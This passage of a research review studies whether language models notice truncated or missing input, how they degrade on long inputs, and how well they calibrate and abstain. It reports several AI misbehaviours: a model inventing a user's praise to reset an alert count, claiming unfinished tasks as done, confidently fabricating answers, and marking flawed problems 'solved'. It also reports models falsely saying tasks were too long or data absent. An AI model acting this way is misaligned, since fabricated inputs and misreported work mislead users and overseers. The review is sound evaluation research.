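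As with Phantom-0, every prompt in both sets has something missing, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate. The gaps are also easy to infer, since a prompt that names an attachment gives the model something to check for. The results don't show how Mythos Preview would respond to a report that arrived without its last 128 pages.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its section on honesty and hallucinations relies on an automated audit instead of repeating the test with 500-prompt sets. In the audit, AI investigators put the model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another AI scores the model's behaviour on several dozen measures.

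One measure is input hallucination, which the audit defines as inventing or seriously misrepresenting "the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". The new model did this significantly less than earlier ones. It also claimed less often to have finished tasks it hadn't. The definition is broader than before, because it includes false statements about a file that arrived intact. A lower score could therefore mean that the model is better at recognising missing files, more accurate about the files it has, or both.

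The audit separately measures important omissions, meaning failures to mention facts that the user would clearly want to know. A model that noticed a file was truncated but didn't mention it would presumably score worse on this measure. The new model's score was broadly similar to those of other recent models, so its improvement in input hallucination doesn't establish that it volunteers more warnings.

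Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models. The scorer rates nearly every session on every measure, including sessions where an input hallucination was unlikely, so the averages are hard to interpret on their own. The investigators and the scorer are versions of Claude Mythos 5 and could share blind spots with the model they examine. The audit simulates compaction, but Anthropic lists very long sessions among the audit's weak points, and a model is most likely to lose part of its input in those sessions.

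Anthropic still found an instance of this problem while monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1. The model was supposed to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response, but it claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. Nobody had sent or referred to such a message. Anthropic classed this with other erratic behaviour that it saw in fewer than 1 in 100,000 completions.

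Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the summary doesn't specifically mention missing input. For Claude Opus 5, however, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A model that answers confidently about a document may therefore still have noticed something wrong.

### Finding the lines that someone removed

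Users are more likely to lose part of a document than all of it. AbsenceBench, which Harvey Fu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models can find such gaps. The model receives an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and has to list the missing lines.

In a small example, the original might be the sequence 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19, 22 and the copy 4, 7, 13, 16, 22, so the correct answer would be 10 and 19. The real documents are number sequences, poems and pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). They average about 5,000 tokens, so they fit easily into a modern context window.

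The benchmark scores answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model finds with the share of its listed lines that are missing. If four lines are removed from a poem and a model lists three of them plus one line that is still there, it gets 75% on both measures, so its F1 is 75%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, averaged 69.6%. It scored 96% on number sequences, 73% on poems and 40% on pull requests.

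The differences between the three kinds of text make sense. In a regular sequence like the one above, the gap is obvious even without the original. A poem is less predictable, and a pull request may contain many nearly identical lines, so a model can easily match a missing line to a similar one that is still there.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to detect a removed line because it leaves no token to attend to. As evidence, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by more than a third on average. The marker gave the model a token to attend to, but it also showed where each gap was, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. The result is therefore better evidence that marking gaps helps than that attention causes the problem.

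A model can also do the task without attending to a gap, by looking for each line of the original in the copy. If it writes out this search, it needs a lot of text for a long document.

AbsenceBench gives the model the original text and tells it that something is missing. In ordinary truncation, such as when a user uploads a damaged file, the model has neither the original nor the warning.

In another respect, truncation can be easier to recognise, because the model doesn't have to identify the lost text to report that some is missing. A low score on AbsenceBench therefore doesn't imply that a model would overlook text that had been cut off at the end. The benchmark is more relevant to a system that keeps the uploaded file and asks a model to compare it with the text that arrived, although ordinary software can make that comparison exactly. The published scores are also for models from early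 2025 and before, so they aren't reliable estimates for the models of late 2026.

### Answering from too little text

In a 2024 paper called Sufficient Context, Hailey Joren and colleagues studied a problem closer to that of the engineer with the dam report. They looked at models that answer questions from retrieved passages, and called a set of passages sufficient if it contained enough information for a definite answer. This let them separate errors that models made even though the passages contained the answer from errors they made because the passages didn't contain it.

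Large models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the passages contained enough information to answer the question. When the passages didn't, these models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made mistakes or abstained even when the passages were sufficient.

Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no passages and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Without passages, it usually declined to answer. Related text apparently made it much more likely to answer, even though the text didn't settle the question. If the same is true of uploaded files, a model could be more likely to answer incorrectly when it receives half a report than when the upload fails completely.

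The researchers also had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge, as a separate task, whether passages were sufficient. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts about 93% of the time. A model can thus be good at recognising insufficient text when asked to, and still answer from it when asked something else. The researchers then combined a sufficiency judgment with the answering model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain. This raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percentage points among the questions that the models did answer.

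However, an input can seem sufficient to answer a question even when part of it is missing. If a user asks for the height of a dam and the passages never mention it, a careful reader can see that the answer isn't there. But the engineer asked about unrepaired defects, and the first 172 pages of the report describe plenty of them. Those pages seem to contain an answer, so a judge of sufficiency that missed the signs of a cut would approve both the truncated report and the complete one.

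### The missing experiment

None of these experiments truncates an ordinary document, asks an ordinary question about it and counts how often the model mentions the cut without being asked. Phantom-0 and Anthropic's prompts refer to an input that is missing entirely. AbsenceBench gives the model the original alongside the altered version and asks for the differences. Sufficient Context measures whether models answer correctly or abstain, not whether they report that a document is incomplete.

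A suitable test could start with several hundred complete reports and make three shortened versions of each. The first would stop in the middle of a sentence. The second would stop at the end of a chapter but keep a table of contents that lists the missing chapters. The third would stop at the same place, with the missing chapters also removed from the table of contents. The model would get the same question about the complete report and each shortened version, with no hint that anything might be missing. The share of complete reports for which it warned of missing text would give the false-alarm rate that the other tests lack.

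The version without any traces would check the test itself. If models reported a cut there more often than in a complete report of the same length, the researchers would have accidentally left a clue in the text. Repeating the test with a one-line notice from the harness would then show how many of the remaining failures occur because models lack evidence, and how many occur because models don't mention the evidence they have.

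## Experiments on long inputs that arrive whole

When all 300 pages of the dam report reach the model, nothing has been cut, but the model can still overlook page 280. To find out whether it notices that it is using the text badly, researchers need to measure both its accuracy and its confidence or abstention rate at each input length. If confidence falls along with accuracy, the user gets some warning; otherwise, the answers get worse but look the same. Researchers have measured accuracy at many lengths, but few have also measured confidence or abstention.

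### How long-input tests work

The standard test is called needle in a haystack. A tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asks the model a question that only that sentence answers. The tester then moves the needle to different depths and lengthens the text around it. Models get almost perfect scores on the simplest version, in which the question shares words with the needle and with little else in the text.

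*Context Rot* (2025), from the retrieval company Chroma, tested 18 models on harder versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle was a classmate's tip to write every week. The distractors included a professor's best tip, the classmate's worst advice and a tip the writer no longer believed in. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, and these differences grew as the text got longer.

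NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the words shared by the question and the needle. It might ask which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. As Chroma points out, 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so the benchmark tests more than reading. Chroma instead varied how closely the needle resembled the question. The stronger models could match even dissimilar pairs in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster on those pairs than on similar ones. Each pair stayed the same at every length, so the added text must have caused the fall.

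Other tests require the model to use many passages at once. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, such as eight for a poem about rain, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between points and has to trace outwards from one of them. The engineer's question about unrepaired defects is closer to these tasks than to a search for a single needle. But a longer GraphWalks input also contains a bigger network, so a lower score may be partly due to a harder problem.

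### How much degradation remains

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used a passage best when it was near the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle. In 2025, Chroma found no notable effect of position in its needle test, but all 18 models still got worse as inputs grew. The models also did worse on 306 questions about chat histories when given the full history, about 113,000 tokens, than when given only the relevant extracts, which averaged 300 tokens.

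Scores rose quickly in 2026. The table gives results on the eight-needle version of MRCR. The first three come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey published in March, and the others from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% |
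| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

In the last column, the OpenAI scores cover inputs from 512,000 to 1 million tokens, while the Claude and Gemini scores are for 1 million. Even so, the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra is very large. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on his technology blog, Willison (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. In November, OpenAI announced an even newer model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

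Scores still fall more on GraphWalks as inputs get longer. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, according to Agentpedia, a website that cites Anthropic's system card. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. The newest models from different companies are hard to compare because OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card lists only one long-input test, ProgramBench.

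As errors become rarer, a larger share of warnings are false, as happens when few uploads lose pages. If a model again warns about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and its MRCR score is treated as the share of answers it gets right, about 68% of warnings would be correct at GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the longest inputs, but only about 19% at GPT-6 Astra's.

None of these scores shows whether a model recognises its remaining errors. OpenAI's announcement also gives an internal hallucination rate, which fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't report how the rate varies with input length.

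### Abstaining and answering wrongly

Chroma looked at what models wrote when they failed. With four distractors in the text, Claude models invented the fewest answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to write that they could find no answer. GPT models invented the most answers, often worded confidently.

Accuracy scores don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, as with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. In the chat-history test, Claude models had the largest accuracy gap between short extracts and full histories. Chroma attributes much of that gap to abstention, so the accuracy figures alone could make Claude seem the worst at handling long inputs.

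But Claude's abstentions were not accurate reports either. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. The chat history contained both dates, which were six days apart. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it couldn't tell because "the specific dates for these events are not provided in the chat history".

The reply usefully warned the user that the model had no answer, but it gave the wrong reason. A user who believed it might go looking for a file that was never lost. "I couldn't find the dates" would have been true and more helpful. The mistake fits the account of attention dilution, in which a model is in nearly the same state whether it overlooked a passage or never received it.

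Google DeepMind's *Michelangelo* (2024), by Vodrahalli and colleagues, included an early test of abstention on long inputs. In its "I don't know" task, models answer multiple-choice questions about a long text. Many of the questions can't be answered from the text, and "I don't know" is always an option. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) goes further by instructing models in the prompt to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when that is the case, and adding "Don't make it up."

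Both designs remind the model that it can abstain, so they don't test whether it would do so unprompted. Unanswerable questions also can't distinguish careful from poor reading, since a model that missed the entire text could get them all right by always choosing "I don't know".

### Accuracy and invented answers in 35 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest study to measure accuracy and abstention together. Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. Some questions asked about people or things that weren't in the documents, or about details that a document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, usually by making up an answer.

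Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, with 32,000 tokens of documents. Of these, 26 also took the test at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000. These five show how varied the results were:

| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens | Fabrication rate at the same lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% / 88% / 83% | 7% / 8% / 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% / 64% / 62% | 29% / 39% / 43% |
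| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 79% / 60% / 52% | 26% / 31% / 26% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86% / 83% / 57% | 18% / 10% / 47% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% / 86% / 38% | 7% / 14% / 72% |

Fabrication usually rose much less than accuracy fell. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points, while fabrication rose by a median of only 2.7 points. Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at the longer length. For the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 21 points from the shortest length, and fabrication rose by a median of 11 points.

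For the typical model at 128,000 tokens, most of the lost accuracy came from questions that the documents did answer, so Roig's claim that rising fabrication drives much of the decline seems too strong. The published scores imply that trick questions make up about a third of the total, so a 2.7-point rise in fabrication would account for only about 1 point of lost accuracy. GLM 4.6 at 200,000 tokens is a clear exception, since it invented answers to nearly three-quarters of the trick questions.

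Qwen3 4B lost 28 points of accuracy by 200,000 tokens, but its fabrication rate did not rise. This could reflect good self-monitoring, but a model that simply becomes more likely to deny that information is present will also do well on trick questions. Llama 3.1 8B may have done this. Its fabrication rate fell from 40% to 32% at 128,000 tokens, but it also became much worse at finding facts that were there.

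Roig doesn't report how often each model wrongly said that something in the documents wasn't there. The accuracy scores count such a denial the same as any other wrong answer, so they can't show whether a model that failed to find information in a long document warned the user or guessed. The study also includes no closed models, and its results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or the latest versions of Claude.

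### Confidence as the input grows

A more direct method is to ask a model how confident it is while changing only the length of the input. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, came close to this by putting passages from Shakespeare before maths problems. On olympiad questions, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and its written reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell by only 2.5 points.

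The models mainly cut back on checking their answers. In a related model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer became 12% shorter, while the reasoning after it became 36% shorter. Qwen3-32B briefly mentioned the Shakespeare text and called it irrelevant, but the text evidently still had an effect.

Rodionov and colleagues then tested whether the extra text itself suppressed the checking. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no extra text in front and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" were also less than half as common with the Shakespeare.

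They measured confidence in the same way, by interrupting the reasoning and asking for a score. For reasoning that the model had originally written with Shakespeare in front, the share of cases with the highest score was:

- 41% with no extra text
- 48% with 128 tokens of extra text
- 85% with 16,000 tokens of extra text

The reasoning was identical each time, so the irrelevant text must have raised the model's confidence. Users need confidence to fall instead, because long irrelevant text generally lowered accuracy in the paper's other experiments.

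The higher confidence doesn't prove that the model became overconfident. The confidence test used MATH-500, an easier set of problems on which even much smaller models in the paper scored above 90%, so the model's confidence may have moved closer to its actual accuracy. The largest losses of accuracy also came from other models and harder problems. To show that confidence and accuracy diverge, an experiment would need to record both for one model on the same difficult questions.

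The paper suggests a practical remedy, which is to remove the irrelevant text before asking the model to recheck its reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had produced with Shakespeare at the start of its input and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still there and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% the model scored without any extra text. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3% after the text was removed.

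Such measurements are rare. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues, largely from studies of forgetting and contradiction, that models' stated confidence stays high as they lose effective access to earlier parts of a conversation, and that this keeps them from recognising their own errors. The paper also surveys the technical reports for every major frontier model released after GPT-4 and finds that none compares confidence with correctness. Developers who publish accuracy at 1 million tokens have therefore not published the comparison that would show whether their models notice their errors.

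Software can't easily catch a model's failures to process its input by measuring perplexity, which is low when the model predicts text well. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which perplexity stayed low even when the model had no access to the relevant information. One likely reason is that most words are predictable from the words just before them, so a good average can hide a failure on the few that depend on a distant part of the input.

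At least after training, a model can abstain when it has lost the evidence it needs to answer. To save memory, some systems discard part of what a model has stored about its input. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) trains a small add-on to abstain when the discarded part held the answer. The add-on could have learned simply to abstain whenever much of the input was gone. To test this, the researchers held the length constant and replaced only the tokens that contained the answer with others chosen at random. Abstention rose sharply, so the add-on was responding to the content. The same control would improve tests of ordinary models. These experiments used inputs of up to only 16,000 tokens.

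### Judging that a task is too long

A model can also misjudge the space it has for its own answer. Even with a running token count, like the one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive, it has to estimate how many tokens a task will need. The company Cognition coined the term "context anxiety" for changes in Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its token limit. Researchers look for statements that a task is too long to complete; they don't measure a feeling.

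In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied these statements using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 12 take 4,095.

Six models attempted 270 puzzles, and a panel of language models searched their reasoning for claims that the task exceeded their capacity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made such claims in 73% of its failures, DeepSeek R1 in 66%, Kimi K2 Thinking in 42%, o4-mini in 20%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5%. The token counts that Anthropic gives Sonnet 4.5 may not explain its low share, because it is also a newer model than Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an even lower share without them.

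Igbinedion and colleagues treat the claims as false alarms because all the puzzles fit within the models' limits. This interpretation is most convincing for the smaller puzzles. If each move takes about 10 tokens to write, a 7-disk solution needs only about 1,300 tokens. A 12-disk solution needs about 41,000, which leaves limited room for reasoning in a model that can write 60,000.

The researchers blame poor estimates of length. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. The estimates were 24% too high when the model had claimed that the task was too long and 19% too low when it hadn't. But a model that gives up writes a short answer, so if it then estimates the length of a full solution, its estimate will exceed what it wrote, whatever it believed at the start. Asking for the estimate before the attempt would test the explanation better.

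Accuracy was also 15 points lower when a model made such a claim, after the researchers allowed for differences between models and puzzle sizes. A model that was already struggling with a puzzle might be more likely to make the claim, so this doesn't show that the claim caused the failure.

A training experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained gpt-oss-20b on correct reasoning that contained no such claims, using puzzles with even numbers of disks, and tested it on odd numbers. On 7-disk puzzles, the rate of these claims fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3% to 7%. The original model was therefore right that it would probably fail, but it gave the wrong reason, since 127 moves would easily have fitted. On a different task, finding the shortest path across a small grid, accuracy rose from 3% to 30%, so the model could do better there than it first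 did.

Training models not to make these claims could also stop them from giving correct warnings. A 20-disk puzzle takes more than a million moves, or roughly 10 million tokens, and a model should say it can't write them all out. *Lost in Context* includes no impossible puzzles of this kind, so it can measure false alarms but not correct warnings.

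## Tests of whether models know what they know

Most research on self-knowledge in language models concerns facts. Testers ask a question the model has to answer from its training, then compare the model's confidence with whether the answer is right. The ability to recognise gaps in factual knowledge extends only partly to a model's input. A model with that ability may not recognise that it never received page 280 of the dam report.

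### Four measures of self-knowledge

Suppose a user asks which dam is the tallest in Switzerland, and the model correctly answers Grande Dixence. A tester could examine its self-knowledge in four ways:

- Ask how confident it is. The model might write "95%", which is its stated confidence.
- Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". This probability is known as P(True), and might be 85%.
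- Ask the same question ten times. If eight replies name Grande Dixence and two name Mauvoisin, the agreement is 80%, however the replies word it.
- Ask something the model can't know, such as the height of the dam that the user's grandfather helped to build, and check whether it abstains.

We can learn little about the quality of a confidence measure from a single question. Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 60%, and gets two wrong. Its average confidence is 82% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 22 percentage points. To compute the usual calibration error, researchers group answers with similar confidence, measure this gap in each group and average the gaps.

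A separate measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the right answer has higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Lowering every confidence by 22 points would make the average confidence match the accuracy but leave the AUROC unchanged.

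### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for these tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They mainly studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, and the models seemed biased against choosing it. On open questions, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, usually stayed near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers first also improved its judgement, mostly on short-answer tasks.

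They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". For each trivia question, the training target was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task, where it rose to 0.85 once training included that task.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, often worsens calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in a model trained on human ratings, but a single adjustment that evened out its probabilities largely corrected the problem. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

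*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretraining can produce calibrated models, measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its samples agree 70% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of text. Pretraining should therefore remove the mismatch, provided the model can roughly predict its answer before it starts writing. In the paper's experiments, models without post-training were reliably calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. Calibration was not reliable in models with post-training or in models that reasoned step by step, which can't easily predict what answer their reasoning will reach.

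Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make models severely overconfident, and that earlier remedies still left models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes this overconfidence to training updates that depend only on the reward and ignore the model's uncertainty.

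Some recent models are nevertheless fairly well calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error was about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A model's confidence can be informative even about unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. An audit removed 13 of the conjectures. The stated probabilities were a useful guide to which attempts would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.714.

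### Questions that a model should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It sorts the questions into six kinds: questions with no known answer, false premises, information that may be out of date, matters of opinion, missing details in the context, and unclear intent. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A caveat or a partial answer that points out the gap also counts as abstaining.

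The questions with missing details most closely resemble input failure. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by copying maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a tank that holds 900 litres and drains at 30 litres a minute would become "How long does the tank take to empty?" They did not warn the model, and they kept the answerable originals in the test as a control. But these gaps are much easier to notice than a gap at the end of a long report, because the remaining question makes little sense alone.

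Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. Abstention also fell in maths and science, which such training emphasises. Giving a model more room to reason generally raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often made up details that were missing from the questions.

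The two models expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. They may have detected the gap and not reported it, but counting those doubts as abstentions also produced more false alarms. One of the models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length, so doubt in its reasoning is weak evidence that it had noticed a specific problem.

Earlier stages of post-training had mixed effects on abstention. In Tülu 3, a series of open models released after each stage, it improved on most kinds of question but got worse when the context lacked details. Most of that drop came in the first stage, when the model learned from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few incomplete prompts.

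OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a recall on AbstentionBench of 0.53 for GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons before answering, and 0.44 for its predecessor, o3. GPT-5 thinking therefore answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. On OpenAI's missing-image test, the share of deceptive answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 thinking. OpenAI had trained the new model on requests with important content removed, including images. The model evidently improved much more at recognising a missing image than at abstaining in general, so a score on one test is a poor guide to the score on the other.

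### When the passage is wrong

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how a supplied passage changes a model's confidence. A confabulation is a fluent but false answer. They asked three small open models questions with no passage, with a correct passage, or with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to mislead. They sampled 15 answers to each question in each condition and estimated the model's uncertainty from the scores it gave to possible next tokens.

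Correct passages made the answers more accurate and less uncertain. Misleading passages often made nearly all 15 answers wrong. On questions that a model usually got right from memory but usually got wrong after reading a misleading passage, its uncertainty should have risen, but it generally fell. Given a passage in which an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, Qwen2.5-7B named him as president with higher token scores than it had given Joe Biden without the passage.

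Part of this effect may come from copying. Zhou and colleagues averaged the least uncertain tokens in each answer, and a name that has just appeared in a passage is easy to predict. Even so, agreement and token scores would both have failed as warnings here.

In a test of ways to pick out wrong answers, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.78 across three models and three sets of questions. A probe that averaged the model's internal activations over several tokens scored between 0.70 and 0.83, and beat P(True) in all nine comparisons. But the models seem to have answered these questions from memory, so the test doesn't show whether either method would catch an error caused by a bad passage.

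### Judging an input and answering from it

Models may answer from insufficient passages even when they can recognise the problem if asked to judge them, and the same happens with faulty questions. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* using FaultyScience, a set of more than 15,000 flawed questions from about 100 students. In one question, some decks contain 543 club cards, and Jake holds 561 of them, then returns 111. GPT-4 calculated that the decks now contained 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake couldn't hold more clubs than there were.

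The test used 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable. Each model received every question in three forms: on its own, with a request to mention anything that prevented an answer, and with a direct request to judge whether it had such a problem. The table gives the share of faults that each model recognised:

| Model | Question alone | With a hint | Asked to judge |
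|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

The real gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every test question was faulty, so a tendency to raise false alarms could only have improved the scores in the last column. The scores in the first column may also be too low, because a reply had to recognise the fault and not answer a corrected version of the question. Asking a model directly is also not always the better way to find out what it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when asked whether it knew the answer.

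Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 had found the fault in a question only when asked to judge it. In about 35%, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. In another 12%, it seemed to favour a helpful-looking reply over an objection. They attribute these failures to models writing token by token without first deciding whether to answer. But models write their judgements token by token too, so the wording of the request must also matter.

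Their remedy, DeIllusionLLM, makes that decision an explicit first step. The model outputs a marker for either "diagnose" or "answer", then writes the matching reply. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own judgements and answers, giving the single marker as much weight as the rest of the reply. Given each question on its own, the trained model recognised 68% of faults, up from 11%. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 34%.

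A version trained on GPT-4's replies improved less, to 43%, but its published breakdown gives some idea of how often it raised false alarms. This version wrote a diagnosis for about 77% of the faulty questions, 13% of a set of sound questions about causation, and none of the GPQA questions.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version, which served as a control, and a version that a single change made impossible. The models received both versions without a warning that some problems were impossible, and had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models rarely rejected valid problems, except for gpt-oss-120b, which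 rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but 11 solved a corrected version and still reported "solved". In one problem, the left end of a beam should have lifted by 3.49 mm, but a gauge recorded a 2.84 mm drop. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, set the reading aside and marked the problem as solved. Software that read only the status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply.

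The results depended heavily on the reply format. Yang and Wang later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9 in a fresh run with the old format, but solved only 19 of the valid ones, down from 24. The results also varied between runs. With the old format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in its first three runs but only 12 in a later one. A model's usual reply is therefore an unreliable guide to what it can detect. Asadi and colleagues also found this when one added sentence about a missing image changed GPT-5.1's answers.

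### From knowing facts to knowing what was read

To recognise a gap in either its knowledge or its input, a model has to tell whether it has the information it needs and report when it doesn't, even if its training rewarded guessing. The best evidence for a shared ability comes from P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and their largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They had trained P(IK) only on questions without articles, so what the model had learned about its memory carried over to text in its context window.

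Noticing that a useful text is present is easier than noticing that part of it is missing. Hints that led to wrong answers on maths problems still raised P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, though less than correct hints did. Kadavath and colleagues also incidentally cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens. P(IK) rose less with longer articles, which they suggest was because the answer was harder to find, but some of the cuts may also have removed the answer. Comparing P(IK) between truncated articles that kept the answer and those that lost it would have directly tested whether the model could detect input failure.

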